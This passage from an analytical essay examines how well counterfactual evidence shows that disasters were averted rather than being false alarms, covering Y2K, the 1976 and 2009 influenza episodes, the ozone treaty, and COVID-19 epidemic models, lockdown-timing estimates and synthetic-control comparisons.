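The lack of failures in 1999 was a good reason to worry less, but it did not rule out several failures in 2000. If failures were independent and the expected number in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. Gartner's proportions would then imply between five and six failures of critical systems in 2000. Many organisations had also repaired their systems by 1999, so that year does not reliably show what unrepaired systems would have done.

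Some organisations had reasons to overspend regardless of the risk. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any breakdown and might be sued, while one who paid for a full check could credit it if nothing went wrong in January. Quiggin also complains that Australia's only official report on the programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The available evidence suggests that repairs to critical systems were worthwhile and that much of the remaining work was not, but nobody has shown how much was spent on each.

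### The influenza pandemic of 2009

The 2009 influenza warning was right about how far the virus would spread. A new H1N1 strain appeared in Mexico and the United States in April, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. By July there were 134,000 laboratory-confirmed cases and 800 deaths in 122 countries, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*. Governments responded with a rapid vaccination effort.

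Many people had expected something much deadlier, and some accused the WHO of exaggerating. In a newspaper article described by Inside Story, two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, complained that the WHO had stopped requiring a pandemic to involve a completely new virus and severe disease, shortly before a virus appeared that met only the looser definition. They blamed rigid planning, while others suspected the influence of drug companies. An independent committee that reviewed the WHO's handling of the pandemic, also chaired by Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticised the WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity.

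Confirmed counts added to the confusion. At first they made the 2009 virus look too lethal, since the July figures imply that it killed 0.6% of patients. Early counts had the same effect in Germany in 2020. Later the count of deaths made the 2009 pandemic look too small. By the end of August 2010 the WHO had received reports of 18,449 confirmed deaths, which led some people to question whether the response had been excessive. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, by Simonsen and colleagues, explains that this total greatly understates the harm because laboratories confirm only a minority of influenza deaths. It uses statistical models to estimate that the pandemic caused between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009, about seven to eleven times the confirmed count.

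People often compared the confirmed deaths with estimates for ordinary winter influenza, which include deaths without a laboratory test. Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010) complained in *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* that the debate lacked comparable figures. A Dutch study, *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality*, therefore used the same method for pandemic and seasonal influenza. It measured how weekly deaths from all causes rose and fell with influenza-like illness, adjusting for the weather, another common respiratory virus and other seasonal effects.

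| Netherlands | 2009 pandemic | Average seasonal epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 612 | 1,956 |
| Deaths under age 5 | 77 | 16 |
| Years of life lost | 15,845 | 17,908 |

The pandemic killed less than a third as many people as an average winter epidemic, but its victims lost almost nine-tenths as many years of life in total. Each lost about 26 years on average, compared with about nine in a normal season, because far fewer of them were over 75. These are rough estimates, and the range for seasonal deaths is 0 to 3,990. Still, they show why "milder than ordinary flu" and "unusually deadly for children" could both describe the pandemic fairly.

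Like excess mortality, these figures measure the harm that occurred, not the deaths that vaccines and other precautions prevented. Because the virus infected people all over the world, researchers could measure how dangerous it was, which they couldn't do in 1976. Their results make it unlikely that the response prevented a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918. But the pandemic still killed more than 100,000 people, so "false alarm" is a poor description of it.

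### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs release chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out CFCs under a treaty called the Montreal Protocol.

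In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without CFC regulation, using a model that combined chemistry with changes in wind and sunlight. In this "world avoided", people kept releasing CFCs at the rate seen before regulation, according to NASA's *What Would have Happened to the Ozone Layer*. By 2065, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone, Paul Newman said in a talk covered by Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. Ultraviolet radiation at ground level had roughly doubled.

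This counterfactual is firmer than the others because scientists can check much of it directly. They can measure the reactions in a laboratory and look for the same chemicals in the atmosphere, and Newman and colleagues report that both kinds of evidence support the link between CFCs and ozone loss. Unlike the spread of a virus, these reactions do not depend on how worried people are. The treaty provided a further test when countries cut production and the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere declined, in Newman's words, "as we expected".

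The simulation's weakest assumption is about how people would have acted without the treaty. Even one of Newman's co-authors, Richard Stolarski, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did. Without it, some governments might have restricted CFCs on their own, and some companies might have switched to other chemicals. Lower emissions would have delayed the damage, but CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so even fairly low emissions would have built up.

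CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the simulation did not include their effect on sea surface temperature, according to a blog post, *It’s official*. Gaps like this make the exact figure of two-thirds uncertain, but they give little reason to doubt that the loss would have been severe.

The preparedness paradox applies to the ozone treaty's success too. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that the ozone hole had never been much of a threat, since people had stopped talking about it.

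### How well the evidence settles each case

The table ranks the four cases by how clearly the evidence separates an averted disaster from a false alarm.

| Rank | Case | Best-supported reading | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ozone layer | Averted disaster | How much CFC people would have released without the treaty |
| 2 | Swine flu, 1976 | False alarm | Why the virus died out at Fort Dix |
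| 3 | H1N1, 2009 | Real but moderate threat | How many deaths the response prevented |
| 4 | Year 2000 problem | Real fault, with excessive spending on repairs | What would have happened if nobody had made repairs |

The 1976 swine flu outbreak ranks a close second to the ozone layer because the virus disappeared before anyone could learn how dangerous it was or how well it would have spread outside an army camp. The dates alone show that the vaccine did not end the outbreak, and that conclusion is as secure as anything known about the ozone layer. If the army's routine isolation of recruits contained the virus, even the label "false alarm" would need qualifying.

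The 2009 pandemic ranks above the Year 2000 problem because researchers measured its harm carefully, using methods that others can check. Yet the computer problem should have been the easiest of the four to settle because, unlike an epidemic, it could be rerun. A programmer can copy an unrepaired program, set the clock to 1 January 2000 and see what happens. Organisations ran many such tests before the date to find faults. Governments could have estimated fairly well what the repairs prevented if they had collected the results from a random sample of systems and recorded which faults would have stopped an essential service and which would only have printed the wrong year.

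## Epidemic models of a pandemic without measures, or with earlier ones

Researchers can't rerun an epidemic in a real country, so they rerun it in a model. Many of the best-known estimates of deaths averted by pandemic measures come from these simulations.

### How a model produces a counterfactual

Scott, Gandy and colleagues (2021), in *epidemia*, describe a fairly simple model of this kind, developed largely at Imperial College London. In it, the number of new infections on day *t* is

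*i*ₜ = *R*ₜ × Σ *i*ₛ *g*ₜ₋ₛ.

The sum runs over all earlier days *s*, and *g* is the share of a person's onward infections that happen a given number of days after that person caught the virus. The sum therefore counts the people who could pass on the virus that day, giving more weight to those at their most infectious. The number of deaths on day *t* is

*d*ₜ = *f* × Σ *i*ₛ *π*ₜ₋ₛ,

where *f* is the infection fatality rate and *π* is the probability that someone who dies of the infection does so a given number of days after catching it.

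Researchers usually take *g*, *f* and *π* from other studies, then use a computer to find values of R that make the model's deaths match the reported deaths. If *f* is 1%, ten deaths a day imply about 1,000 infections a day some three weeks earlier, or 2,000 if *f* is really 0.5%. The estimate of R depends mainly on how fast deaths rise or fall, so an error in *f* has much less effect on it than on the estimated number of infections.

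The researchers produce a counterfactual by changing R and leaving everything else alone. To model a country without measures, they hold R at its value before any measures began. To model a country that acted earlier, they move the fall in R to an earlier date. They then run the equations again and calculate the difference in deaths between the two runs. Larger models add age groups, hospitals and care homes, or simulate individual people, but the procedure is the same. Researchers often estimate the deaths averted by vaccines this way too, removing the vaccine from the model instead.

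Fitting the model shows roughly when R fell, but not why. Holding R at its starting value assumes that it would not have fallen without the measures. Moving its fall a week earlier assumes that people would have responded the same way then, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill. Even good data on deaths cannot confirm either assumption.

### Report 9

Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial published the most famous of these counterfactuals, known as Report 9, on 16 March 2020. Britain still had too few deaths to fit a model closely, so they took their main assumptions from outbreaks elsewhere. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that, with no response, the virus would infect about 81% of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

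These totals are close to what we get by multiplying the population, the share infected and the infection fatality rate, which gives about 480,000 deaths for the 66 million people in Great Britain. The totals assume that governments take no measures and people don't change their behaviour. Ferguson's team called this scenario unlikely and used it as a baseline for comparing policies. If governments only isolated cases, quarantined their households and distanced older people, the model still gave about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain.

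Wood and Wit (2021) write in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* that Report 9 was a major part of the official case for the first British lockdown. The government advised people to avoid social contact on the day the report came out and announced the lockdown a week later, so the conditions under which the report projected 510,000 deaths never arose. Critics nevertheless compared that figure with the much lower number of deaths that followed and called it a failed forecast. Critics of the German interior ministry's scenario made the same mistake.

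Later evidence largely supported the assumptions behind the 510,000 figure. The English antibody survey of summer 2020 gave an infection fatality rate of 0.90%. A later Imperial model, fitted to far more data, estimated the rate at 1.00% at the start of the first wave and the initial R at 2.8, so Report 9's values for both were slightly low.

Subtracting the actual deaths from 510,000 does not show how many lives the lockdown saved either, because the difference also includes the effects of voluntary caution and the earlier advice.

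### Eleven European countries

By June 2020, researchers had enough data on deaths to fit epidemic models. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) fitted a model like the one above to deaths in 11 countries, from the start of their epidemics to 4 May. They estimated that R fell from an average of about 3.8 to 0.66. When they held R at its starting value in each country, the model gave 3.1 million more deaths (95% interval 2.8 to 3.5 million).

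The 3.1 million deaths are about 0.8% of the 11 countries' roughly 375 million people. With an infection fatality rate near 1%, the virus would have had to infect around four in five people, most of them by mid-April, while people carried on as normal.

Flaxman and colleagues called their counterfactual "illustrative only" and wrote that R would have fallen even without government measures, which would make their figure too high. They also noted that the model ignored extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, an omission that would bias the figure downward.

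People repeated the number without the caveat. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said that measures such as lockdown and school closures "have saved about 3.1 million lives". *The coronavirus response*, a critical article on the Imperial models, cites a report that the Belgian state used the paper in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

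Most of the scientific criticism concerned a different result, that lockdowns had reduced R by 81% while the effects of the other measures could not be separated. In the model, R could change only on a day when a government introduced a measure. Each measure had the same proportional effect on R in every country, but the last one, which in most countries was the lockdown, could have an additional effect specific to that country.

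The problem showed in Sweden, where R also fell below 1 without a lockdown. A group at Lund University reran the published code and found that the model attributed a 71% reduction in R to a ban on public events in Sweden, but a reduction of less than 2% to the same kind of ban in the other ten countries. When the group changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the model attributed the large reduction to that measure instead. Kristian Soltesz, a member of the group, said the original result "seemed almost too good to be true". He also said that the measures could well have worked, but that this model could not show how well each one did.

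Flaxman and colleagues answered in the same journal with *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020). In their original paper, they had already let lockdown have a completely separate effect in each country, and its effect remained large in all of them. This makes it less likely that a few countries with many deaths were driving the result, but it does not address the Lund group's main objection, because R could still change only on the dates of government measures. If people gradually became more careful during March, the model had to attribute the resulting fall in transmission to one of the measures, most likely the last.

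Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary on the paper, objected that R falls even without measures as a virus runs out of people to infect. Homburg is the finance professor who had called the German lockdown superfluous. R does fall this way, but the effect was far too small to matter here. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that at most 4% of people in the 11 countries had caught the virus by 4 May, and early antibody survey results were broadly consistent with that. Immunity in 4% of the population would lower an R of 3.8 to about 3.65, not to 0.66.

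The Lund criticism does not affect the 3.1 million figure much, because that figure comes from holding R at its starting value and doesn't depend on which measure brought R down. But the figure still assumes that nobody would have reacted without government measures, so it overstates what those measures achieved.

### Locking down a week earlier

Asking what would have happened if a country had acted a little earlier avoids some of these difficulties, because people respond to the virus in both scenarios. Even a short delay can matter a lot because infections grow exponentially. If they double every 3.5 days, a lockdown that starts a week later begins with four times as many infections. If it then works equally well, the rest of the wave is four times as large, so acting a week earlier would avert three-quarters of the deaths.

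In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) estimated that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day at first, doubling every 3.6 days. Growth slowed to about 6% a day after the government advised distancing in mid-March, and cases fell by about 4% a day once the lockdown took effect. They estimated that moving both the advice and the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced cases by 74% and averted about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. It would also have cut the time needed in full lockdown to bring cases down to the same level from 69 days to 35.

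Other estimates are lower. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) fitted a much more detailed Imperial model to each of seven English regions, using hospital admissions, bed occupancy, virus tests and antibody surveys as well as deaths. The table shows their estimates for the first wave, up to 1 July 2020.

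| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Acting a week later would have multiplied deaths by 2.7, but acting a week earlier would only have roughly halved them. Arnold and colleagues cite a similar American estimate that acting a week earlier would have averted 54% of the deaths reported by early May.

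The effect can be smaller than fourfold for two reasons. Growth may already have slowed by the time a lockdown begins, because people have started to stay at home. If infections grow by 6% a day, they increase only 1.5-fold in a week. A lockdown also does little to reduce spread between people who cannot avoid each other. In the Knock model, infections in English care homes kept rising after the lockdown began and peaked between 31 March and 20 April, depending on the region. Care homes accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths by 1 August.

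Timing mattered much less at the end of the lockdown, when the epidemic was already shrinking, than at the start, when it was growing rapidly. Knock and colleagues estimated that extending the lockdown by two weeks would have averted about 8,300 deaths by 2 December.

### Whether infections were already falling

Wood and Wit rebuilt the Knock model to see how much its results depended on its assumptions. Knock and colleagues represented changes in transmission with straight lines that could bend only at 12 dates, most of them dates when the government changed its policy. Wood and Wit used a flexible curve instead and corrected two of the delays assumed in the course of the illness. In their version, R was probably below 1 some days before the March lockdown, whereas in the original it was well above 1 in every region.

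Wood (2021) had already reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*. He worked back from the dates of deaths, using the usual length of the illness, and found that fatal infections were probably declining before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown.

Some people die much sooner after infection than others, so a sudden fall in infections shows up as a gradual fall in deaths. A flexible curve used to reconstruct infections from those deaths might therefore place the start of the fall too early. Wood and Wit checked that their assumption of smoothness did not produce their result, so this is less of a worry, but a difference of a few days is still hard to establish from deaths that came weeks later.

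If Wood is right, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution reduced infections more than the Imperial team thought, and the lockdown reduced them less. He and Wit write that their result does not mean lockdowns had no effect, since a lockdown could still have made infections fall faster. Acting earlier could also still have made a substantial difference. If advice alone was enough to make infections fall, giving it a week earlier would have avoided a week of rapid growth.

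However, Wood and Wit object more broadly to the counterfactual figures. The model left out infections caught in hospital, which reportedly made up a quarter of hospital cases at times, and it could not separate the effects of policy from those of the weather. A model can leave such things out and still match past deaths because its other parts adjust to make up for them, but those adjustments might not be right for a different lockdown date. They conclude that there is "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many people would have died with different lockdown dates.

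This is a fair objection to treating any one of the numbers as precise, but it seems too strong if it means that we can say nothing about timing. Arnold and colleagues used a much simpler method with different data, and they cite two other models that put the British deaths averted at about 28,000 and 30,000. All these methods rely on rapid growth in the first half of March, which is well established.

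### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions during the pandemic. Its executive summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* repeats the 23,000 without a range. The figure comes from Knock and colleagues, and is the difference between 48,600 deaths with the actual lockdown and 25,600 with the earlier one.

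The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, looked into the claim after a complaint. Its director general, Ed Humpherson, wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026. He stressed that he was questioning only how the Inquiry had presented the numbers, not its conclusions about when the lockdown should have begun.

Humpherson found that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the result was. If we take the 48,600 deaths as fixed, the interval in the table above implies that an earlier lockdown would have averted between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. That range doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong, as Wood and Wit believe.

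He also found that the summary risked misleading readers about which scenario the 23,000 figure described. It mentioned only an earlier lockdown, but Ferguson, who had given the figure to the Inquiry in evidence, confirmed to the regulator that the scenario also included earlier voluntary measures. In that scenario, on about 9 March the government advised people to keep their distance, and on about 16 March it imposed the lockdown. Knock and colleagues had not stated this explicitly in their paper, so the Inquiry's mistake was understandable.

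At Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, moving both the advice and the lockdown a week earlier avoids a week of growth at 21% a day, which reduces cases by about three-quarters. Moving only the lockdown avoids a week of growth at 6% a day, which reduces cases by about a third. This rough calculation uses a different model, so we should not apply it directly to the 23,000, but it suggests that much of the benefit could have come from giving the advice earlier.

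In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted the criticism about certainty, agreeing that "established" was "too definitive". He pointed to the more careful wording in the main report, that locking down a week earlier "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. He said the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries and would publish his letter alongside the report.

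Connah did not accept that the other point made any difference. He wrote that Knock and colleagues had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". He stood by Hallett's finding that a mandatory lockdown should have begun a week earlier, which would have saved many thousands of lives, because she had based it on all the evidence and not on one model.

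Connah is right that the finding does not depend on the exact figure. But the clarification changes the meaning of the 23,000, which is an estimate of the benefit of starting the whole response a week earlier. It does not measure how much of that benefit required a legal order. The Inquiry's summary says that if restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all". Someone who believes that has a particular reason to separate the effects of early advice from those of an early lockdown.

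The figure also only counts deaths up to 1 July 2020. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, presumably because fewer people would have had immunity, though they added that the government could have avoided this by bringing its autumn measures forward. Otherwise, some of the 23,000 deaths might only have been delayed until the winter.

### Almost a million deaths in Canada

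Models that cover a longer period need more assumptions. Ogden, Turgeon and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases*, estimated what would have happened in Canada up to the end of March 2022. They worked for the Public Health Agency of Canada, which had helped run the response they were assessing. Their model simulated 100,000 people representing the Canadian population, along with the arrival of new variants, the vaccination programme and the gradual loss of immunity. The table shows the median number of deaths in 100 runs of each scenario.

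| Public health measures | Vaccines | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As they happened | As they happened | 48 |
| None | None | 2,034 |
| As they happened | None | 947 |
| None | As they happened | 849 |
| Lifted in July 2020 | As they happened | 583 |
| Lifted in March 2021 | As they happened | 350 |
| Lifted in July 2021 | As they happened | 131 |
| Lifted in November 2021 | As they happened | 70 |

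A death rate of 2,034 per 100,000 with neither measures nor vaccines would mean about 770,000 deaths in a country of 38 million. Ogden and colleagues put the toll at "up to 800,000" in the body of the paper but at "almost a million" in the abstract, which is the version most people will read.

The table also shows why we cannot add the lives saved by measures to those saved by vaccines. Compared with doing nothing, measures alone averted 1,087 deaths per 100,000 and vaccines alone averted 1,185. Together they averted 1,986, fewer than the sum, because the measures prevented infections in some people whom the vaccines would have saved.

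Vickers, Hardie and colleagues (2023), in a critique with the same title, argued that the model was unreliable. Their best point is that the simulated people became more careful only when the government imposed measures, in proportion to how strict the measures were, and went back to normal when it lifted them. In the scenario without measures, simulated Canadians therefore went about their usual lives while more than 2% of the population died. Vickers and colleagues cite studies showing that real people changed their behaviour out of fear of infection, often before the rules required it.

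They also noted that the model's baseline, which was meant to reproduce what had happened, gave about 18,000 deaths, while Canada had recorded more than 38,000. Ogden and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that they had left out the deadly outbreaks in hospitals and care homes. They reasoned that their counterfactual figures must therefore be too low as well. Leaving out those outbreaks may have lowered the figures, but it does not offset the error from ignoring voluntary caution, which could be far larger.

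Vickers and colleagues also complained that nobody had tested how the results changed with the main assumptions. The paper gives a range of 1,938 to 2,115 deaths per 100,000 for the scenario without measures or vaccines, but this range reflects only chance differences between runs of the same model. In this scenario, there are about 204,000 infections per 100,000 people, so the average Canadian catches the virus twice in about two years. The death total therefore depends heavily on how well a first infection protects people from dying of a second, and a different assumption about this could move it well outside the stated range.

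Other parts of the critique are weaker. Vickers and colleagues suggest that doctors had effective early treatments, citing studies of ivermectin, a drug that large trials had already found ineffective against COVID-19. They also prefer a lower infection fatality rate for Canada, 0.59%, but at that rate the model would still project about 450,000 deaths if nothing else in it changed.

They also call it "an amazing coincidence" that provinces with different measures all brought deaths down to nearly the level expected without a pandemic. This resembles the reasoning behind the preparedness paradox. According to Ogden and colleagues, the larger provinces reimposed restrictions whenever hospitals were in danger of filling up and relaxed them when cases fell. Governments that adjust their measures to the same warning sign will tend to end up with similar results, so the similarity can be explained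 without coincidence.

The Canadian study supports the view that an uncontrolled epidemic would have been very deadly. It is weak evidence for any particular number of deaths averted by the government, because it leaves out people protecting themselves, the most likely alternative to government measures.

### Separating caution from orders

A recent German study tries to put that alternative into the model. Schulte, Leithäuser and Mohring (2026), in *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics*, studied four German states from February to December 2021. They wrote the rate of transmission as a product:

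transmission = constant × season × rules × self-protection.

Case numbers and intensive care figures reveal only the product, so the researchers needed some way to tell the last two factors apart. They assumed that the effect of the rules stayed constant until the state changed them and then jumped to a new level. Self-protection, by contrast, rose and fell with the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The reduction in transmission from self-protection was

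*η* ÷ (1 + e^(−*δ*(*r* − *ζ*))),

where *r* is the number of intensive care patients per 100,000 people, *η* is the largest possible reduction, *ζ* is the number of patients at which people reach half of it, and *δ* is how sharply they react around that point.

In Rhineland-Palatinate, the best-fitting values were *η* = 0.676, *δ* = 2.2 and *ζ* = 0.95. With 0.29 patients per 100,000, the lowest level that year, self-protection reduced transmission by about 13%. At 0.95 patients the reduction was 34%, and at the peak of 4.81 it was almost 68%. The same curve was fitted to the whole year, but the effect of each set of rules was fitted only to the weeks when those rules applied. If transmission fell as intensive care units filled up, with no change in the rules, the fall would appear in the model as self-protection.

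Schulte and colleagues found that, most of the time, the rules reduced transmission more than self-protection did. But when intensive care was at its fullest, self-protection removed between 68% and 82% of the transmission that remained after the rules, depending on the state. If rules have already cut transmission by 60%, for example, removing 70% of the remainder cuts it by a further 28% of the original amount.

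They then removed each factor in turn. When they removed self-protection but kept the rules, infections rose to many times the real number. When they removed the rules, they let self-protection respond to the larger number of patients in the simulation, as it presumably would in real life. This is clearly better than holding R at its starting value. Infections still rose far above the real number, and even the greatest caution observed that year would not have stopped the spring wave, except partly in Hesse. Schulte and colleagues conclude that Germany needed both the rules and self-protection in 2021.

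The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the shapes assumed for the two factors. The data determined their product well, but the estimates of each factor were much less certain. States also tended to tighten their rules when hospitals were filling up and people were becoming more careful, so rules and caution often changed together. If people grew tired of precautions during the year, a single curve for the whole period would be wrong, and the difference might be counted as an effect of the rules.

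Schulte and colleagues call their scenario without self-protection "purely academic", because a government would have tightened its rules if infections had risen that high. They also doubt that the number of intensive care patients directly made people careful, and treat it as a stand-in for how threatened people felt.

The data could not show how careful people would have been without any rules, because in 2021 no German state was without rules while its intensive care units were full. Schulte and colleagues suggest studying places and times with few or no measures, where self-protection would be easier to see.

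## Comparisons between places that responded differently

In the spring of 2020, some places had few legal restrictions or adopted them later than their neighbours. Researchers have used these differences to estimate the effect of legal orders beyond that of people's own caution. They use the outcome in one place to estimate what would have happened in another under a different policy, so their results depend on how similar the outcomes would have been under the same policy.

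### Difference-in-differences

The difference-in-differences method compares changes in two places, such as a region that orders people to stay at home and one that does not.

| Region | Weekly deaths before | Weekly deaths after | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the order | 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.5-fold |
| Without the order | 30 | 90 | 60 | 3-fold |

Weekly deaths rose by 30 in the region with the order and by 60 in the region without it, so the order is estimated to have averted 30 deaths a week. The regions do not have to start with the same number of weekly deaths, because comparing changes cancels out lasting differences between them, such as an older population in one. But the estimate is correct only if weekly deaths in the region with the order would also have risen by 60 without it.

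This assumption is doubtful in an epidemic because infections multiply. If deaths in the first region had tripled without the order, as they did in the second, they would have reached 60 a week instead of 80, and the order would have averted only 10.

COVID-19 deaths occur about 26 days after infection on average, so most deaths in the first two weeks after an order come from infections that preceded it. Governments also tend to tighten their rules when an outbreak is getting worse, which can make strict rules appear to increase deaths even if they reduce them. Finally, the regions must not affect each other. If infected people cross the border, or an order in one region frightens people in the next, the second region no longer shows what would have happened without an order.

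### Synthetic control

Often no single place makes a good comparison, so researchers can use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of several places chosen to match the place of interest before their policies diverged. In this invented example, country X never locks down, while A and B lock down after week 3. The weekly figures are infections per million people.

| Country | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Deaths per million by autumn |
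|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 22 | 44 | 300 |
| A | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 80 | 300 |
| Mix of 60% A and 40% B | 11 | 22 | 44 | 180 |

The mix matches X exactly in the first three weeks, so we can use its 180 deaths per million to estimate what X would have had with a lockdown. By this estimate, a lockdown would have prevented 40% of X's deaths.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because infections were doubling every week in all three countries. Suppose a fourth country, C, locked down and also had 11, 22 and 44 infections per million, but ended up with 320 deaths per million. C alone would match X just as well, and would imply that a lockdown slightly increased deaths. The method therefore needs a long run of earlier data, which a new virus does not provide. *Two Burning Questions on COVID-19*, an early memo by Agarwal, Alomar and colleagues (2020), suggested that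 10 to 30 days might be enough. It found that moderate falls in people's movement, of 10% to 40%, brought most of the reduction in deaths, but its predictions were tested against only about two weeks of data.

Some researchers compare places at the same stage of their outbreaks instead of on the same dates, but this can put a place whose outbreak and lockdown both came early in the control group. Carneiro, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Lockdown effects in US states*, counted days from each state's first confirmed case. They estimated that without lockdowns, the states that locked down would have had twice as many cases within about three weeks. Their six control states included California, although it locked down almost two weeks before Florida, which they counted as a lockdown state. They studied 58 days in each state. Because California's first case came in January, its 58 days ended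 in late March, before its lockdown could affect the case counts, while Florida's ended in late April.

By then Floridians had seen weeks of alarming news that Californians had not seen at the same stage, so some of the twofold difference is probably due to caution that Florida's order did not cause. Carneiro and colleagues acknowledge that lockdowns were introduced alongside other policies, but argue that the lockdowns account for a sizable part of the effect.

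### Shopping on both sides of a county line

Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, avoided much of this problem by comparing businesses on the same dates within the same commuting zone, a group of counties that share a local economy. Some counties in a zone had stricter orders than others (NBER, *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*). People on either side of a county line faced much the same outbreak and saw the same news, so a difference in visits was more likely to come from the orders. The economists used phone-location data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020.

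Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal orders explained only 7 of them, according to the study's abstract in Chicago Booth's *Fear, Not Government Shutdowns, Chilled the Economy*. Goolsbee and Syverson attributed most of the rest to fear of infection. In a follow-up covering two later periods, described by the Becker Friedman Institute, they again found that orders had modest effects and that people went out less where more residents had died.

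Spillovers could bias the 7 points in either direction. If one county closes its shops and residents drive to the next county instead, the comparison counts both the visits lost in the first county and those gained in the second, which exaggerates the order's effect. If an order alarms people on both sides of the county line, the comparison misses that part of its effect. The study therefore shows what an order added where people were already worried, but not how they would have behaved if no county had issued one. Visits to businesses also leave out much of the contact that spreads a virus, such as contact in schools and private homes.

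### How orders can be a small part of a large response

Even a small share of the fall in visits could make a large difference to infections. Suppose, as a simplification, that R starts at 2.5 and falls in proportion to visits. A 60% fall brings R down to 1, so infections stay level. The 53% fall that would have happened without orders brings it down to about 1.18. After ten rounds of infection, or about 40 days, there would then be five times as many new infections per round as with the orders. If nobody had changed their behaviour, there would be about 9,500 times as many, so voluntary caution accounts for most of the reduction in this example.

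In reality the gap would probably be smaller, because people take more care when infections rise and less when they fall. If closing bars brings infections down, people may see less reason to avoid each other elsewhere, which would offset part of the closure's effect.

Suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people if nobody reacted, 1,100 if people relied on their own caution, and 1,000 with both caution and orders. Caution and orders together would prevent 99% of the 100,000 deaths, while adding orders to caution would prevent about 9% of the remaining 1,100.

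### Sweden in the first wave

Sweden decided against a mandatory lockdown in the spring of 2020, although many Swedes cancelled parties, worked from home and kept their distance. Five studies have used synthetic controls to estimate what a lockdown would have achieved. They are by Born, Dietrich and Müller; Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo; Conyon and Thomsen; Cho; and Ege, Mellace and Menon. *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* (Herby, 2026) collected their results.

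| Study | Data before the lockdown | Estimated effect of a lockdown in the first wave |
|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues | 13 days | 38% fewer deaths |
| Latour and colleagues | 15 days | 40% fewer deaths |
| Conyon and Thomsen | 24 days | 62% to 67% fewer deaths |
| Cho | 25 days | Excess mortality 25 percentage points lower |
| Ege and colleagues | 20 weeks | About 3,400 fewer deaths |

The figure for Conyon and Thomsen is calculated from their estimate that Sweden's death rate was 160% to 200% higher than that of its synthetic control. Born and colleagues' result ranged from 26% to 82% depending on how they set up the comparison.

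In the four studies for which Herby lists weights, Denmark, Finland and Norway together make up 53% to 80% of the synthetic Sweden. The estimates therefore mostly compare Sweden with its Nordic neighbours, whose lockdowns were fairly light. Denmark closed its schools, bars and restaurants in mid-March and banned public gatherings of more than ten people, but it never ordered people to stay at home, and most businesses stayed open. Carneiro and colleagues cite a study which found that spending fell by similar amounts in Sweden and Denmark. If Swedes and Danes cut back their activities similarly, either the Danish closures stopped some especially risky contacts or something else explains why more Swedes died.

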